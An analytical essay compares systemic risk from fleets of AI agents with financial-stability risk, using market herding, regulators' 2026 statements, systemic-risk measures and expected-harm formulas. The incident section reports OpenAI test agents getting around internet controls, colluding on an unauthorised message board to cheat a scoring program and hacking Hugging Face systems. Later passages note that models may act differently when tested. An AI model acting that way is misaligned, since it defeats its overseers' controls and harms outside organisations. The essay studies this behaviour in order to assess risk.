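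Meng and Chen combine the first two processes in one ratio:

*r* = *φρβ*/*λ′*

Here *φ* is the share of investors who use AI, *ρ* is how similar their signals are, *β* is how strongly prices feed back into the values AI is used to predict, and *λ′* is how far a trade moves the price. The model multiplies losses by 1/(1 − *r*). Meng and Chen put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. A loss of 10 percent would become roughly 12 to 15 percent.

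If *β* is zero, so is *r*. Similar signals alone make prices more volatile, but the model amplifies losses only if predictions are self-fulfilling. The multiplier also rises at an increasing rate as *r* grows, so doubling *r* from 0.35 to 0.7 would raise it from 1.54 to 3.33.

Loss of skill makes the problem harder to reverse. A gradual increase in career pressure to use AI can suddenly tip most investors into adopting it. They may not stop using it when the pressure returns to its earlier level, because their own judgment has worsened in the meantime.

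The calibration uses 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 investment managers reported to the American securities regulator between 2013 and 2024. But the reports are quarterly, and most of the period came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Meng and Chen infer 70 percent AI adoption from the growing similarity of managers' portfolios, but portfolios can converge for other reasons, such as the growth of index investing. They estimate *β* from how long prices stay away from underlying values, and acknowledge that proving cause and effect would require a sudden interruption to AI predictions.

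Meng and Chen's best evidence is a comparison of calm and stressful periods. Under stress, the spread of returns was 1.41 times as large as in calm periods among human-driven investors and 1.08 times as large among AI-driven ones, and the latter change was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that AI systems err together in both calm and stressful periods. They note that the sample contained few crises, which makes the test weak.

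A more basic problem is that the result depends heavily on *λ′*. The central estimates of the other three quantities multiply to only about 0.12, so getting *r* between 0.15 and 0.35 requires a *λ′* of roughly 0.34 to 0.78. The formula also seems to conflict with Meng and Chen's argument that AI makes markets shallower, meaning less able to absorb trades. In the formula, the price impact of a trade falls as AI adoption rises, which normally indicates a deeper market. The model gives a plausible account of how the three processes could reinforce each other, but the 18 to 54 percent range is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

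They think AI can improve prices and lower costs at moderate levels of adoption, with varied models and weak feedback. They also don't claim that it always makes markets more dangerous.

### What the Financial Stability Board said in 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 31 August 2026 its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. His most immediate concern about the most advanced AI models was their potential effect on cyberattacks (FSB, 2026). AI companies' models had recently used the internet to hack other organisations.

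Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability* reports that Bailey told financial firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once or strikes technology they share. He also warned that many countries had no procedures for managing the release of such models. His advice to firms concerns common exposure more than herd-like trading. Banks with completely different investments could all lose access to their records through a flaw in the same software.

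When such flaws are found, banks may have to choose between leaving them open and installing patches that have not been tested enough. The FSB had warned in June that rushed or badly applied software patches could spread disruption.

On 15 October, the FSB published twelve practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, including managing dependence on outside AI providers. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB dropped its earlier advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" and that it warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The FSB also recommends that institutions set specific conditions under which an agent must ask for human approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

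These practices are mostly microprudential. A hundred banks could each follow them and still all depend on the same model. Orrick (2026) reports that the FSB also said it had not developed the practices in the June draft to address risks from the most advanced models, although some would help.

FSB members met again in Basel on 16 and 17 November. According to *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, they said that the arrival of advanced AI models had increased risks to the financial system, and they made AI a priority for 2027. They also discussed whether to revise the FSB's guidance to keep up with AI. Much of their concern, however, was about the debt funding AI, which is a separate danger.

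### A crash in AI investment

AI companies could cause a financial crisis even if their models worked perfectly. Data centres are expensive, and companies increasingly borrow to build them. If customers pay less for AI than investors expect, perhaps because cheaper models become available, borrowers may be unable to repay. Banks could reduce this risk by lending less, without changing how any AI system behaves. AI trading systems could also cause a crash, even if nobody had borrowed to build them.

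The Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report, as summarised in CNA's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026), put borrowing for advanced computing at $680 billion by October. Such borrowing made up nearly a third of new investment-grade debt issued by non-financial companies, up from less than 6 percent three years earlier. Total obligations, including guarantees and leases that had not yet begun, could exceed $3 trillion.

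Some of this financing is circular. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large customer. The Federal Reserve thought such arrangements might protect the wider system, because the largest firms could absorb the losses. But it also thought they could leave those firms with much larger exposures than their balance sheets show.

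Losses could reach banks too. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) puts the largest American banks' exposure to technology firms, data centre developers, related financing vehicles and utilities at close to $1 trillion. Barr warned that a reversal in AI investment could force indebted hedge funds and others to sell assets quickly. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank also worried that losses could spread from shares to bonds, but considered euro area banks well placed to absorb shocks.

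The Federal Reserve compared the AI investment boom with telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. The telecommunications boom ended in large bankruptcies, including WorldCom's in 2002, but not in an American banking crisis. The damage from a similar crash now would depend on who bore the losses and how much they had borrowed.

News coverage often combines the two dangers. In the survey published with the Federal Reserve's report, 87 percent of respondents named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent in the spring. Only 23 people or firms responded, and the 20 who named AI gave reasons including cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing profits. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many expect AI systems themselves to cause a crisis.

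The two could still make each other worse. A credit crash could bankrupt an AI provider that many banks depended on, or similar trading models could turn a fall in AI shares into a fire sale.

### What carries over to AI outside finance

The financial case suggests that speed is most dangerous when acting first brings an advantage. Agents that summarise documents can all work quickly without harming each other, but agents that order scarce medicines for different hospitals might behave more like depositors in a bank run, because the last to order could get nothing.

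Perrow's questions can help sort such cases, although the answers in this table depend on how people set up each system.

| System | Unforeseen interactions? | Tightly coupled? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI model advising loan officers at many banks | Few, though the banks share its errors | No, if staff have days to review each loan |
| Trading programs in one market | Yes | Yes, within seconds |
| Agents that move customers' deposits | Few, since bank runs are well understood | Yes, if banks pay out instantly |
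| Agents that write code and build on each other's work | Yes | Only if changes take effect without review |

Requiring human approval would loosen the coupling, but it would run into Perrow's dilemma. Suppose a fleet takes 100,000 actions a day and a person can check one a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day. Checking everything would take more than 200 people. Two or three people could check the riskiest 1 percent, but someone would have to write the rule for selecting those actions in advance, and it could easily miss a harmful combination of actions that each looked harmless.

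A fleet of AI agents may also be harder to stop than a market. In 2010, one exchange could pause all trading in the E-Mini, and others could cancel the worst trades afterwards. When agents from different companies interact on the open internet, there is no common exchange that could pause them or cancel what they have done.

A slow system can still do serious damage. If the loan officers' shared model wrongly recommended rejecting applicants from certain towns, every bank might follow its advice for years. Staff would have time to intervene, but they might never notice the pattern, because each would see only a few of the rejections.

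## Estimating the risk from incidents and warning signs

Researchers can understand how a system would collapse without knowing how likely it is to do so. Economists have tried to estimate the likelihood of collapse for banks from share prices, and ecologists have looked for changes that come shortly before an ecosystem collapses. Both methods need years of regular measurements, but the evidence on AI agents is mostly a few incidents from 2026.

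### What share prices reveal about banks

A bank's value at risk is a loss that the bank should exceed only rarely, for example in 1 week out of 20. In *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier extend the idea to the whole financial system. CoVaR is the system's value at risk when a particular bank is in a particular state. They measure the bank's contribution by ΔCoVaR, the rise in the system's value at risk when the bank goes from a typical week to a very bad one.

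Suppose financial firms as a whole have a 1 in 20 chance of losing more than 4 percent of their market value when Bank A has a typical week, and a 1 in 20 chance of losing more than 10 percent when Bank A is in distress. Bank A's ΔCoVaR is then 6 percentage points.

Adrian and Brunnermeier mainly needed weekly share returns, which they had for all listed American banks, brokers, insurers and real estate companies from 1971 to 2013. But one can't tell from share prices why a bank and the system fall together. The bank's losses may have spread to other firms, or the firms may all have held the same mortgages. ΔCoVaR therefore can't separate contagion from common exposure, as Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge.

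They also warn that risk tends to build up while markets are calm, because calm encourages firms to borrow more. So a measure based only on current prices can show the lowest risk just before a crisis. Their forward-looking version also uses each firm's size, borrowing and reliance on short-term funding. With data up to the end of 2006, it would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR they later measured for the 2007 to 2009 crisis.

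SRISK turns the question around and estimates how much capital a firm would lack if the whole market fell. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, calculate it as

SRISK = *kD* − (1 − *k*) × *W* × (1 − *L*)

where *D* is the firm's debt, *W* is the market value of its shares and *k* is the share of its assets that it ought to hold as capital, which they set at 8 percent. *L* is the share of its market value that the firm would probably lose if the market fell more than 10 percent in a month. They estimate *L* from past share prices, and the rest comes from public accounts and current prices.

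If a firm has debt of 90 and shares worth 10, and the shares would lose half their value, its SRISK is 7.2 − 4.6, or 2.6. After the fall, the firm would have capital of 5 and assets of 95. It would need capital of 7.6, which is 8 percent of 95, so it would be 2.6 short.

By this measure, Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, Morgan Stanley, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were already among the most dangerous American firms in early 2005. Firms' SRISK before the crisis also helped predict which of them would need capital from the Federal Reserve. These results are impressive, but economists developed both measures in response to the 2008 crisis, so that crisis is a fairly easy test of them.

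Older crises are a harder test of systemic-risk measures. *Back to the Future* (Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues, 2018) used share prices and balance sheets from New York banks to test two such measures, CoVaR and SRISK, on eight panics between 1873 and 1933. Both helped identify, up to six months ahead, which banks would lose the most deposits. They were much worse at predicting when a panic would come, and had almost no predictive power during economic expansions. SRISK also gave biased estimates of how much capital banks would lack in every panic except the Great Depression.

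Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2025), in *Systemic Risk Measures*, found a similar pattern in American data from 1895 to 2023. The measures were good at ranking firms by how badly they would do in a period of stress, especially a severe one, and worked best when combined with balance-sheet data. Acharya and colleagues did not try to forecast when such periods would begin. The measures are therefore more useful for deciding which banks to watch than for estimating the chance of a crisis next year. Estimating catastrophic risk from AI is closer to the second task.

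Even four decades of data contain few weeks in which a bank and the financial system both do very badly. If a bank has a bad week 1 time in 20, and the system suffers a severe loss in 1 of every 20 of those weeks, both happen in only 1 week out of 400. That is five or six weeks from 1971 to 2013. The usual statistical method also uses ordinary weeks, but this helps only if the bank and the system are related in much the same way in good times and bad.

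### Why a short record can mislead

Losses have a heavy tail when rare, very large losses make up much of the total. Suppose every AI incident costs at least $1 million, and incidents ten times as expensive are ten times as rare. Out of 1,000 incidents, about 100 would cost more than $10 million, 10 more than $100 million and 1 more than $1 billion. Half of all incidents would cost less than $2 million, but if the worst possible loss were $1 trillion, the average would be about $15 million. More than half of that average would come from the one incident in a thousand that cost over $1 billion.

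If the losses followed an exponential curve instead, with the same 1 in 10 chance of exceeding $10 million, the chance of exceeding $100 million would be only 1 in 10 billion. Someone who had seen 20 incidents, two of them above $10 million, could hardly tell which curve was right. Even under the heavy-tailed curve, the chance that any of the 20 had cost over $1 billion would be only 2 percent.

Interaction is one reason to take heavy tails seriously for AI. If each failure causes slightly less than one more on average, most outbreaks stop after a failure or two, but a few grow very large. We can't tell from this argument how heavy the tail is, and there are far too few incidents to estimate it.

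Systemic risk remains difficult to estimate even with good data. *Making heads or tails of systemic risk measures* (2022) noted that it was still unclear how very large losses affect estimates of CoVaR, a measure of systemic risk that the 2008 financial crisis made popular.

### Do systems slow down before they collapse?

Ecologists have a method that might give warning before a disaster. In theory, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down.

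In a simple model, a share *a* of any disturbance remains the next day, when a new random shock is added. If *a* is 0.5, only 3 percent is left after five days. If *a* is 0.9, 59 percent is left, and at 1 the system never recovers. As *a* rises, each day's measurement becomes more like the previous day's, so autocorrelation increases. The measurements also vary more, because earlier shocks persist as new ones arrive. Their variance is *s*²/(1 − *a*²), where *s*² is the variance of the daily shocks, so it roughly quadruples when *a* goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

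Early warning signals have worked in at least one large experiment. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes how researchers gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation both rose before the lake shifted to a new state.

Warning signs have worked less well where nobody controlled the conditions. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied 18 communities of plant and animal plankton in nine lakes. Only four had gone through what looked like a true tipping point. Most warning signs did no better than chance, although those that combined data on several kinds of plankton did slightly better. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reached a similarly negative conclusion about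 the collapse of honey bee colonies.

Financial crashes may not involve tipping points of this kind. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, examined five American and European share indices and found that variance rose before major crashes, but found no clear rise in autocorrelation. In the formula above, this happens if *a* stays the same while the shocks get larger, so the market may have faced larger shocks rather than become slower to recover.

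Rising variance also produced many false alarms. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 strong warnings, 7 of which were not followed by a known crisis. A warning preceded every crisis they considered, but they counted very early warnings as successes. One began more than three years before the 1929 crash, and another more than four years before the dot-com crash of 2000. If crises had been a tenth as common and the number of false alarms had stayed the same, there would have been about eight false alarms for every correct warning. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict an event as rare as an AI catastrophe.

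A stricter alarm would not necessarily help. *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse* (2018), a study of cryptocurrencies, notes that a high threshold avoids the many warnings a low one produces but catches few events. The right sign to watch may also change from one event to the next. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) found that warning signals differed among seven cascades of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets.

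An AI developer could measure how long a fleet takes to return to its normal error rate after a small fault. But developers often replace models within months, which would interrupt the series of measurements. Recovery times also give no warning of a single large shock to a system that seems healthy, such as a bad update that reaches every user at once.

### What the incidents were like

The clearest large example of common exposure in software is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which was not caused by an AI model. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which prevented further crashes, but staff spent days repairing many computers by hand. The insurance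 analytics firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

The crashes in the CrowdStrike outage did not spread from one computer to another, but some of the disruption did spread afterwards, since a cancelled flight can leave the next flight's crew in the wrong city. The outage is useful evidence about what happens when many organisations depend on one supplier, but not about how often AI models fail.

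The very different incident of July 2026 happened while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

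OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third, Greenblatt, was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the scoring program worked.

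Hugging Face seems to have ended the agents' access before OpenAI knew whose agents they were. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login credentials involved and learned that it had already done so, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on other companies' services, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Much of the known harm was the compromise of these systems and the work of investigating and securing them.

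All three mechanisms may have contributed. The incident mainly involved one research model, and many agents faced the same test, so some might have tried to cheat even without contact, which would be common exposure. The message board allowed methods to pass from one agent to another, which is contagion. The agents also divided up work and pursued a joint aim, which doesn't happen in a faulty update or a chain of bank failures. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this is closest to collusion, because the agents cooperated when people wanted them to work separately.

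These mechanisms would be hard to separate afterwards. If 700 of the 1,200 agents joined through contagion alone, the outbreak formula used for agent fleets would give a branching ratio of about 1.5. But the same number could have joined because they shared a disposition to cheat and learned from the board where to start. The 1,200 also include only agents that used the board, so their behaviour may not be typical of all the agents in the tests.

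Other cases from the same year add evidence but do not form a consistent dataset. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests since April. In one case, harmful software from a model ran on 15 systems. If several tests shared the same mistakes, those mistakes resemble a common cause, while the spread of the software is more like contagion. OpenAI said that further incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

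### Near misses or contained accidents?

The argument that the danger is growing rests partly on how many protections failed in July. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI also missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

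Suppose that a test environment, the developer's monitoring and the target's defences each fail 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000. In July, the test environment failed and OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the agents in time. A model that is very good at finding weaknesses could make all three protections fail together much more often than 1 time in 1,000. Even a near miss that does little damage can therefore show that supposedly separate protections share a weakness.

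Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" and "might be the last one we get". The first claim is easier to defend than the second. The incident showed that a large group of agents could find a way to cooperate against their instructions, but one case cannot show how quickly the danger is growing or whether the next failure will be worse.

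The more reassuring reading is that the attack happened under unusual conditions and did not set off a wider collapse. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and asked the models to hack. OpenAI's technical report says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

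These are good reasons not to treat the attack as a sample of what ordinary AI products do. But the claim about safeguards comes from the company that uses them, and the missed warnings show that detecting an attack does not always stop it. Agents that behaved cautiously while trying to understand a scoring program might also behave differently with another goal.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If none of five similar, independent incidents became a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe per incident could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 20 incidents without a catastrophe, that upper limit would be 14 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 incidents. These figures are upper limits, not best guesses. Other evidence, such as how far the July attack was from endangering essential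 services, suggests the chance is much lower.

It also matters why an event stayed contained. Silicon Valley Bank was only the sixteenth-largest American bank when it failed in 2023, but two others among the thirty largest soon failed too. The authorities protected every depositor at the failed banks and created a new lending programme (Rosengren and Comati, 2026). The limited damage is therefore evidence that the rescue worked, but it doesn't show that the banking system would have coped without one. The equivalent question in the Hugging Face case is what would have happened if the target had been less able to defend itself.

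The evidence is not detailed enough to settle this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour began in May. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed and so did not reliably record what the agents did. AI developers also know far more than anyone else about their own failures. A rise in reported incidents could mean that agents are becoming more dangerous, that there are more of them, or that companies are disclosing more.

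### Observations that could separate the two readings

A useful incident count would account for how much agents are used. If incidents doubled while the hours that agents worked tripled, the number of incidents per hour would have fallen by a third. Investigators would also need to collect the same basic facts about each incident. METR wants them to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

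With such records, the two readings would lead to different predictions.

| What to observe | If cascade risk is growing | If failures remain contained |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million hours of agent work | Rise, even with constant disclosure rules | Stay level or fall |
| Agents affected in a typical incident | Rise faster than the size of fleets | Stay small as fleets grow |
| Spread between companies | One company's agents set off failures in another's | Failures stay with the original operator |
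| Safeguards | Incidents continue with normal safeguards on | Incidents occur mostly in tests with reduced safeguards |
| Detection | Outsiders often notice before the developer does | Developers usually stop the problem before it leaves their systems |
| Recovery from small faults | Takes longer over time | Takes about the same time or less |

The average size of small outbreaks may be an especially useful warning sign, because it should grow well before contagion is strong enough to cause a large one. The average outbreak affects two agents at a branching ratio of 0.5, five at 0.8 and 20 at 0.95. Developers could track this growth before a serious attack occurs by measuring how harmless errors spread, such as a false claim that agents repeat to each other. However, this measure would miss the risk of many agents failing because they are exposed to the same problem.

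Some of these changes could become visible fairly soon. If five incidents a year were normal, chance alone would produce ten or more in only about 1 year out of 30, so a lasting doubling would be hard to miss after two or three years. Estimating the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe would take much longer. Kolt and colleagues point out that waiting for complete information can itself be dangerous, because measures that would have contained a spreading harm early may no longer work once the evidence is clear. They compare this to a pandemic, where closing borders helps most before anyone knows how bad the disease will be.

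## Checking where the comparison with finance breaks down

Banks relied on statistical models for large decisions long before AI agents existed, and regulators developed detailed rules for managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. Nagaraj and Lee examined whether each of these rules, and each of the banks' formulas for losses and capital, would still work for AI agents. The table simplifies their conclusions.

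| Tool in banking | Counterpart for AI agents | Does it carry over? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts who challenge a model | Testers who attack the system (red-teaming) | Partly | Real attackers adapt, and testers need incentives and authority |
| Separate teams to build, oversee and audit | The same three teams | Yes | None listed |
| Inventory of models | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes | The ranking has to determine the safeguards |
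| Review of a model's design | Review of the safeguards around an agent | Yes | None listed |
| Continuous monitoring | Activity logs and checks after model updates | Partly | Conditions change, and a model may notice that it is under test |
| Expected loss | Expected harm | In structure | The factors rise together |
| Probability of default | Probability of a harmful action | Partly | Past cases are few and may not resemble future ones |
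| Loss given default | Severity | Partly | It depends on noticing and repairing the harm |
| Exposure at default | Reach | Partly | Unused permissions become active in an attack |
| One factor that all borrowers share | An attack that affects many agents | Yes | None listed |
| Reverse stress test, which works back from failure to its causes | The same, starting from a catastrophe | Yes, and it matters more | It often points to prevention |
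| Diversification | A larger fleet | No, if the agents share a model | They fail together |
| Capital | Limits and checks on what agents do | No | Harm has no common unit and may be permanent |
| Severe economic scenarios | A range of possible attackers | In a different form | Attackers choose the scenario |

Management processes carry over best from finance to AI. A company can list its agents as a bank lists its models, and rank them by how long they work without review, how much they can access and how easily someone could undo their actions. An agent that sends irreversible payments would then get more scrutiny than one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model. The company should also repeat its checks whenever the developer updates the model.

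This is fairly weak support for the comparison with finance, though. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that these processes are not inherently financial, and a hospital might also keep a list of dangerous equipment and have outsiders inspect it. The parts of the table specific to banking, such as the loss formula and capital, are a better test of the comparison.

### From expected loss to expected harm

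Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan as

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

If a borrower owes $1 million, has a 2 percent chance of defaulting and would leave 40 percent of the debt unpaid, the expected loss is $8,000. Banks cover expected losses through the interest they charge, and they hold capital for losses well beyond that. Nagaraj and Lee's version for an agent is

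expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × reach

Reach is how much the action can affect, such as the number of customer accounts the agent can access. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody can undo. If staff notice 80 percent of harmful actions in time and can reverse 90 percent of those, they undo 72 percent of the harm, and 28 percent remains.

The formula can mislead when its inputs are averages. Suppose attackers target an agent in 1 session out of 10. In an ordinary session, the agent has a 2 percent chance of acting harmfully, 20 percent of the harm is permanent and the agent can reach $10,000. In a session under attack, these figures rise to 20 percent, 60 percent and $20,000. Multiplying the three averages (3.8 percent, 24 percent and $11,000) gives expected harm of about $100 per session. But expected harm is $40 in an ordinary session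 and $2,400 in a session under attack, so the true average is $276.

Multiplying the averages of the three factors underestimates the expected loss because the factors rise together. One attack can make an agent act harmfully, hide the evidence and give the agent access to more accounts. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true figure is $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. Only 3 percent of the simulated sessions are under attack, but they make up 98 percent of the costliest 1 percent of sessions.

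Banks face this problem too, and call it wrong-way risk. For example, a trading partner may come to owe a bank more just as it becomes less able to pay. An AI developer could avoid the error by estimating ordinary sessions and attacks separately, as in the earlier example, so the error is not a good reason to reject the formula. The developer would still need data on attacks, which are rare and keep changing.

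### Whether longer runs are disproportionately dangerous

An agent has more chances to do harm if it works for longer without review. If each step has the same chance *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

Nagaraj and Lee write that when *h* is small, doubling the number of steps raises this probability "super-linearly", which would mean more than doubling it. Under their formula, the probability slightly less than doubles. With their figures of 0.4 percent per step and 12 steps, it is 4.7 percent. With 24 steps, it is 9.2 percent, or 1.95 times as much.

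In general, doubling the length of a run multiplies the probability that it goes wrong by 1 + (1 − *h*)^*T*. This is always less than 2, because some of the runs that go wrong in the second half have already gone wrong in the first. For an agent under attack, Nagaraj and Lee set *h* at 18 percent, so the probability is already 91 percent after 12 steps and can't rise much further.

Longer runs could still be disproportionately dangerous if the chance of harm per step rose, for instance because the agent gathered more permissions or built on earlier mistakes. The closest evidence is about agents failing at tasks, not agents doing harm, and if anything it counts against such a rise. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent's chance of failing stays constant throughout a task. Under that model, an agent that completes half of the tasks that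 take a person one hour would complete a quarter of those that take two hours.

Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the existing data can't show this. Agents tend to fail early at hard tasks, so those still working after a while are mostly on easier ones. The overall failure rate would then appear to fall even if the rate within each task stayed constant. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same tasks many times. Until they do, a developer who doubles the time between reviews should probably expect the chance of harm to roughly double, if it is small to begin with.

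### Actions and adversaries

Nagaraj and Lee think the comparison breaks down partly because a bank's model usually produces an estimate, whereas an agent acts. A credit model that misjudges a borrower does no harm until someone approves the loan, which leaves time to catch the mistake. An agent could send the money itself, and then the scope and permanence of its action matter more than the size of the model's error.

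This difference depends more on how companies use AI than on AI itself. Trading programs acted without anyone's approval in the flash crash of 2010, and a company can still limit an AI agent to making proposals.

Attackers adapt, and this difference from finance is harder to get around. Past default rates help predict future ones because recessions are not aimed at a bank's weak points, but someone attacking an AI agent will look for whatever the last round of tests missed. If the company gets better at detecting ordinary attacks, the attacker may switch to irreversible ones that succeed before anyone can react. Tests can also be less reliable if the model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested.

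Attackers also choose their targets, which makes sharing a model more dangerous. Suppose finding a way to hijack a model costs $100,000, and an attacker can then steal $500 from each company that uses it. If 1,000 companies share the model, the attack brings in $500,000. If the companies divide evenly among ten models and the attack works on only one, it brings in $50,000 and isn't worth the cost. In this case, diversity removes the reason for the attack as well as limiting the damage. But if the same method worked on all ten models, using different ones would not help.

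Nagaraj and Lee tested a set of safeguards against several changes in an attacker's behaviour. A moderate increase in every aspect of the attack at once pushed all the harms to between 1.5 and 2.3 times their limits, while most of the single changes pushed only some harms over their limits. An attacker would probably prefer whatever does the most harm for the least effort, so preparing for one extreme scenario, as a bank might prepare for a deep recession, could be a mistake.

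Finance also has strategic opponents, including fraudsters and market manipulators such as Sarao. Accidents don't adapt, and Nagaraj and Lee show that their simpler model of a shock to the whole fleet still covers a faulty update. The comparison with finance therefore breaks down mainly for deliberate attacks and for models that themselves behave strategically. For these, it may be better to start from what an attack would cost the attacker than from how often attacks have happened, but Nagaraj and Lee leave measuring those costs to future work.

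### Why nothing quite plays the role of capital

A bank with an extra $1 million of capital can absorb an extra $1 million of losses, whether they come from mortgages, company loans or fraud. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent general-purpose buffer.

In finance, capital and losses are both measured in money, but the harms an agent causes often have no common unit. In one session, an agent might expose a customer's records, misdirect a payment and break a regulation. A company could assign a dollar value to each harm, but the figures would hide the value judgments behind them.

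The safeguards aren't interchangeable either. Being able to review more actions doesn't enable staff to reverse more of them. A dollar of capital always covers a dollar of loss, but extra review becomes less useful the more of it a company has. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, one more unit of review reduces the 99th-percentile session loss by $4,056 when there is hardly any review, but by only $589 when there is already a lot.

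Finally, capital only helps with losses that money can repair. A bank that loses $1 million can raise another million, but a company can't make stolen data secret again.

These arguments are much weaker for ordinary financial losses. Nagaraj and Lee themselves calculate a dollar buffer for each of their customer-service agents, because the losses it covers are financial and recoverable. Courts and insurers also put prices, however imperfectly, on data leaks and even deaths. A company with enough capital could compensate its customers and stay in business, which would protect the firms that depend on it. Capital would then serve part of its usual purpose, though it would not undo the original harm.

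### Whether only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm. They use "prevention" to mean making a harmful action impossible, for instance by never giving the agent the password it would need. The alternative is to let the agent act and rely on people or software to stop or reverse its mistakes.

Nagaraj and Lee's proof again uses expected shortfall, this time the average loss across the worst 1 percent of sessions. Suppose 0.59 percent of sessions, or 59 out of 10,000, involve an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. The worst 1 percent consists of 100 sessions, so their average loss is at least 59 × $50,000 / 100, or $29,500. The company in the example has set a limit of $2,500. It can't meet this limit through review or repair, because they assume that neither affects the irreversible losses.

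The paper acknowledges that much depends on this assumption. If review can stop some of the irreversible actions, the minimum loss falls in proportion. In the paper's simulation, these losses are often well above $50,000, and the average over the worst 1 percent is about $148,000. Review that stopped 90 percent of these actions would reduce that average to about $14,800, which is still far too high. Stopping 99 percent would reduce it to about $1,480, which would meet the limit if other losses were small.

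Two reviewers who each caught 90 percent of the irreversible actions would together catch 99 percent if their errors were independent, but two AI models might well miss the same actions. Still, Nagaraj and Lee's best design makes only about 99 percent of these actions impossible, so very good review could achieve much the same result.

The case for prevention is stronger when there are many sessions. In another of their simulations, review can block irreversible actions, but even at its best it lets an irreversible loss through in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 irreversible losses.

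Nagaraj and Lee make a similar argument about monitoring agents while they work. They assume that an irreversible action happens instantly, so nobody can see it begin and stop it. Their conclusion that monitoring can't change the likelihood of such an action follows almost directly from this assumption.

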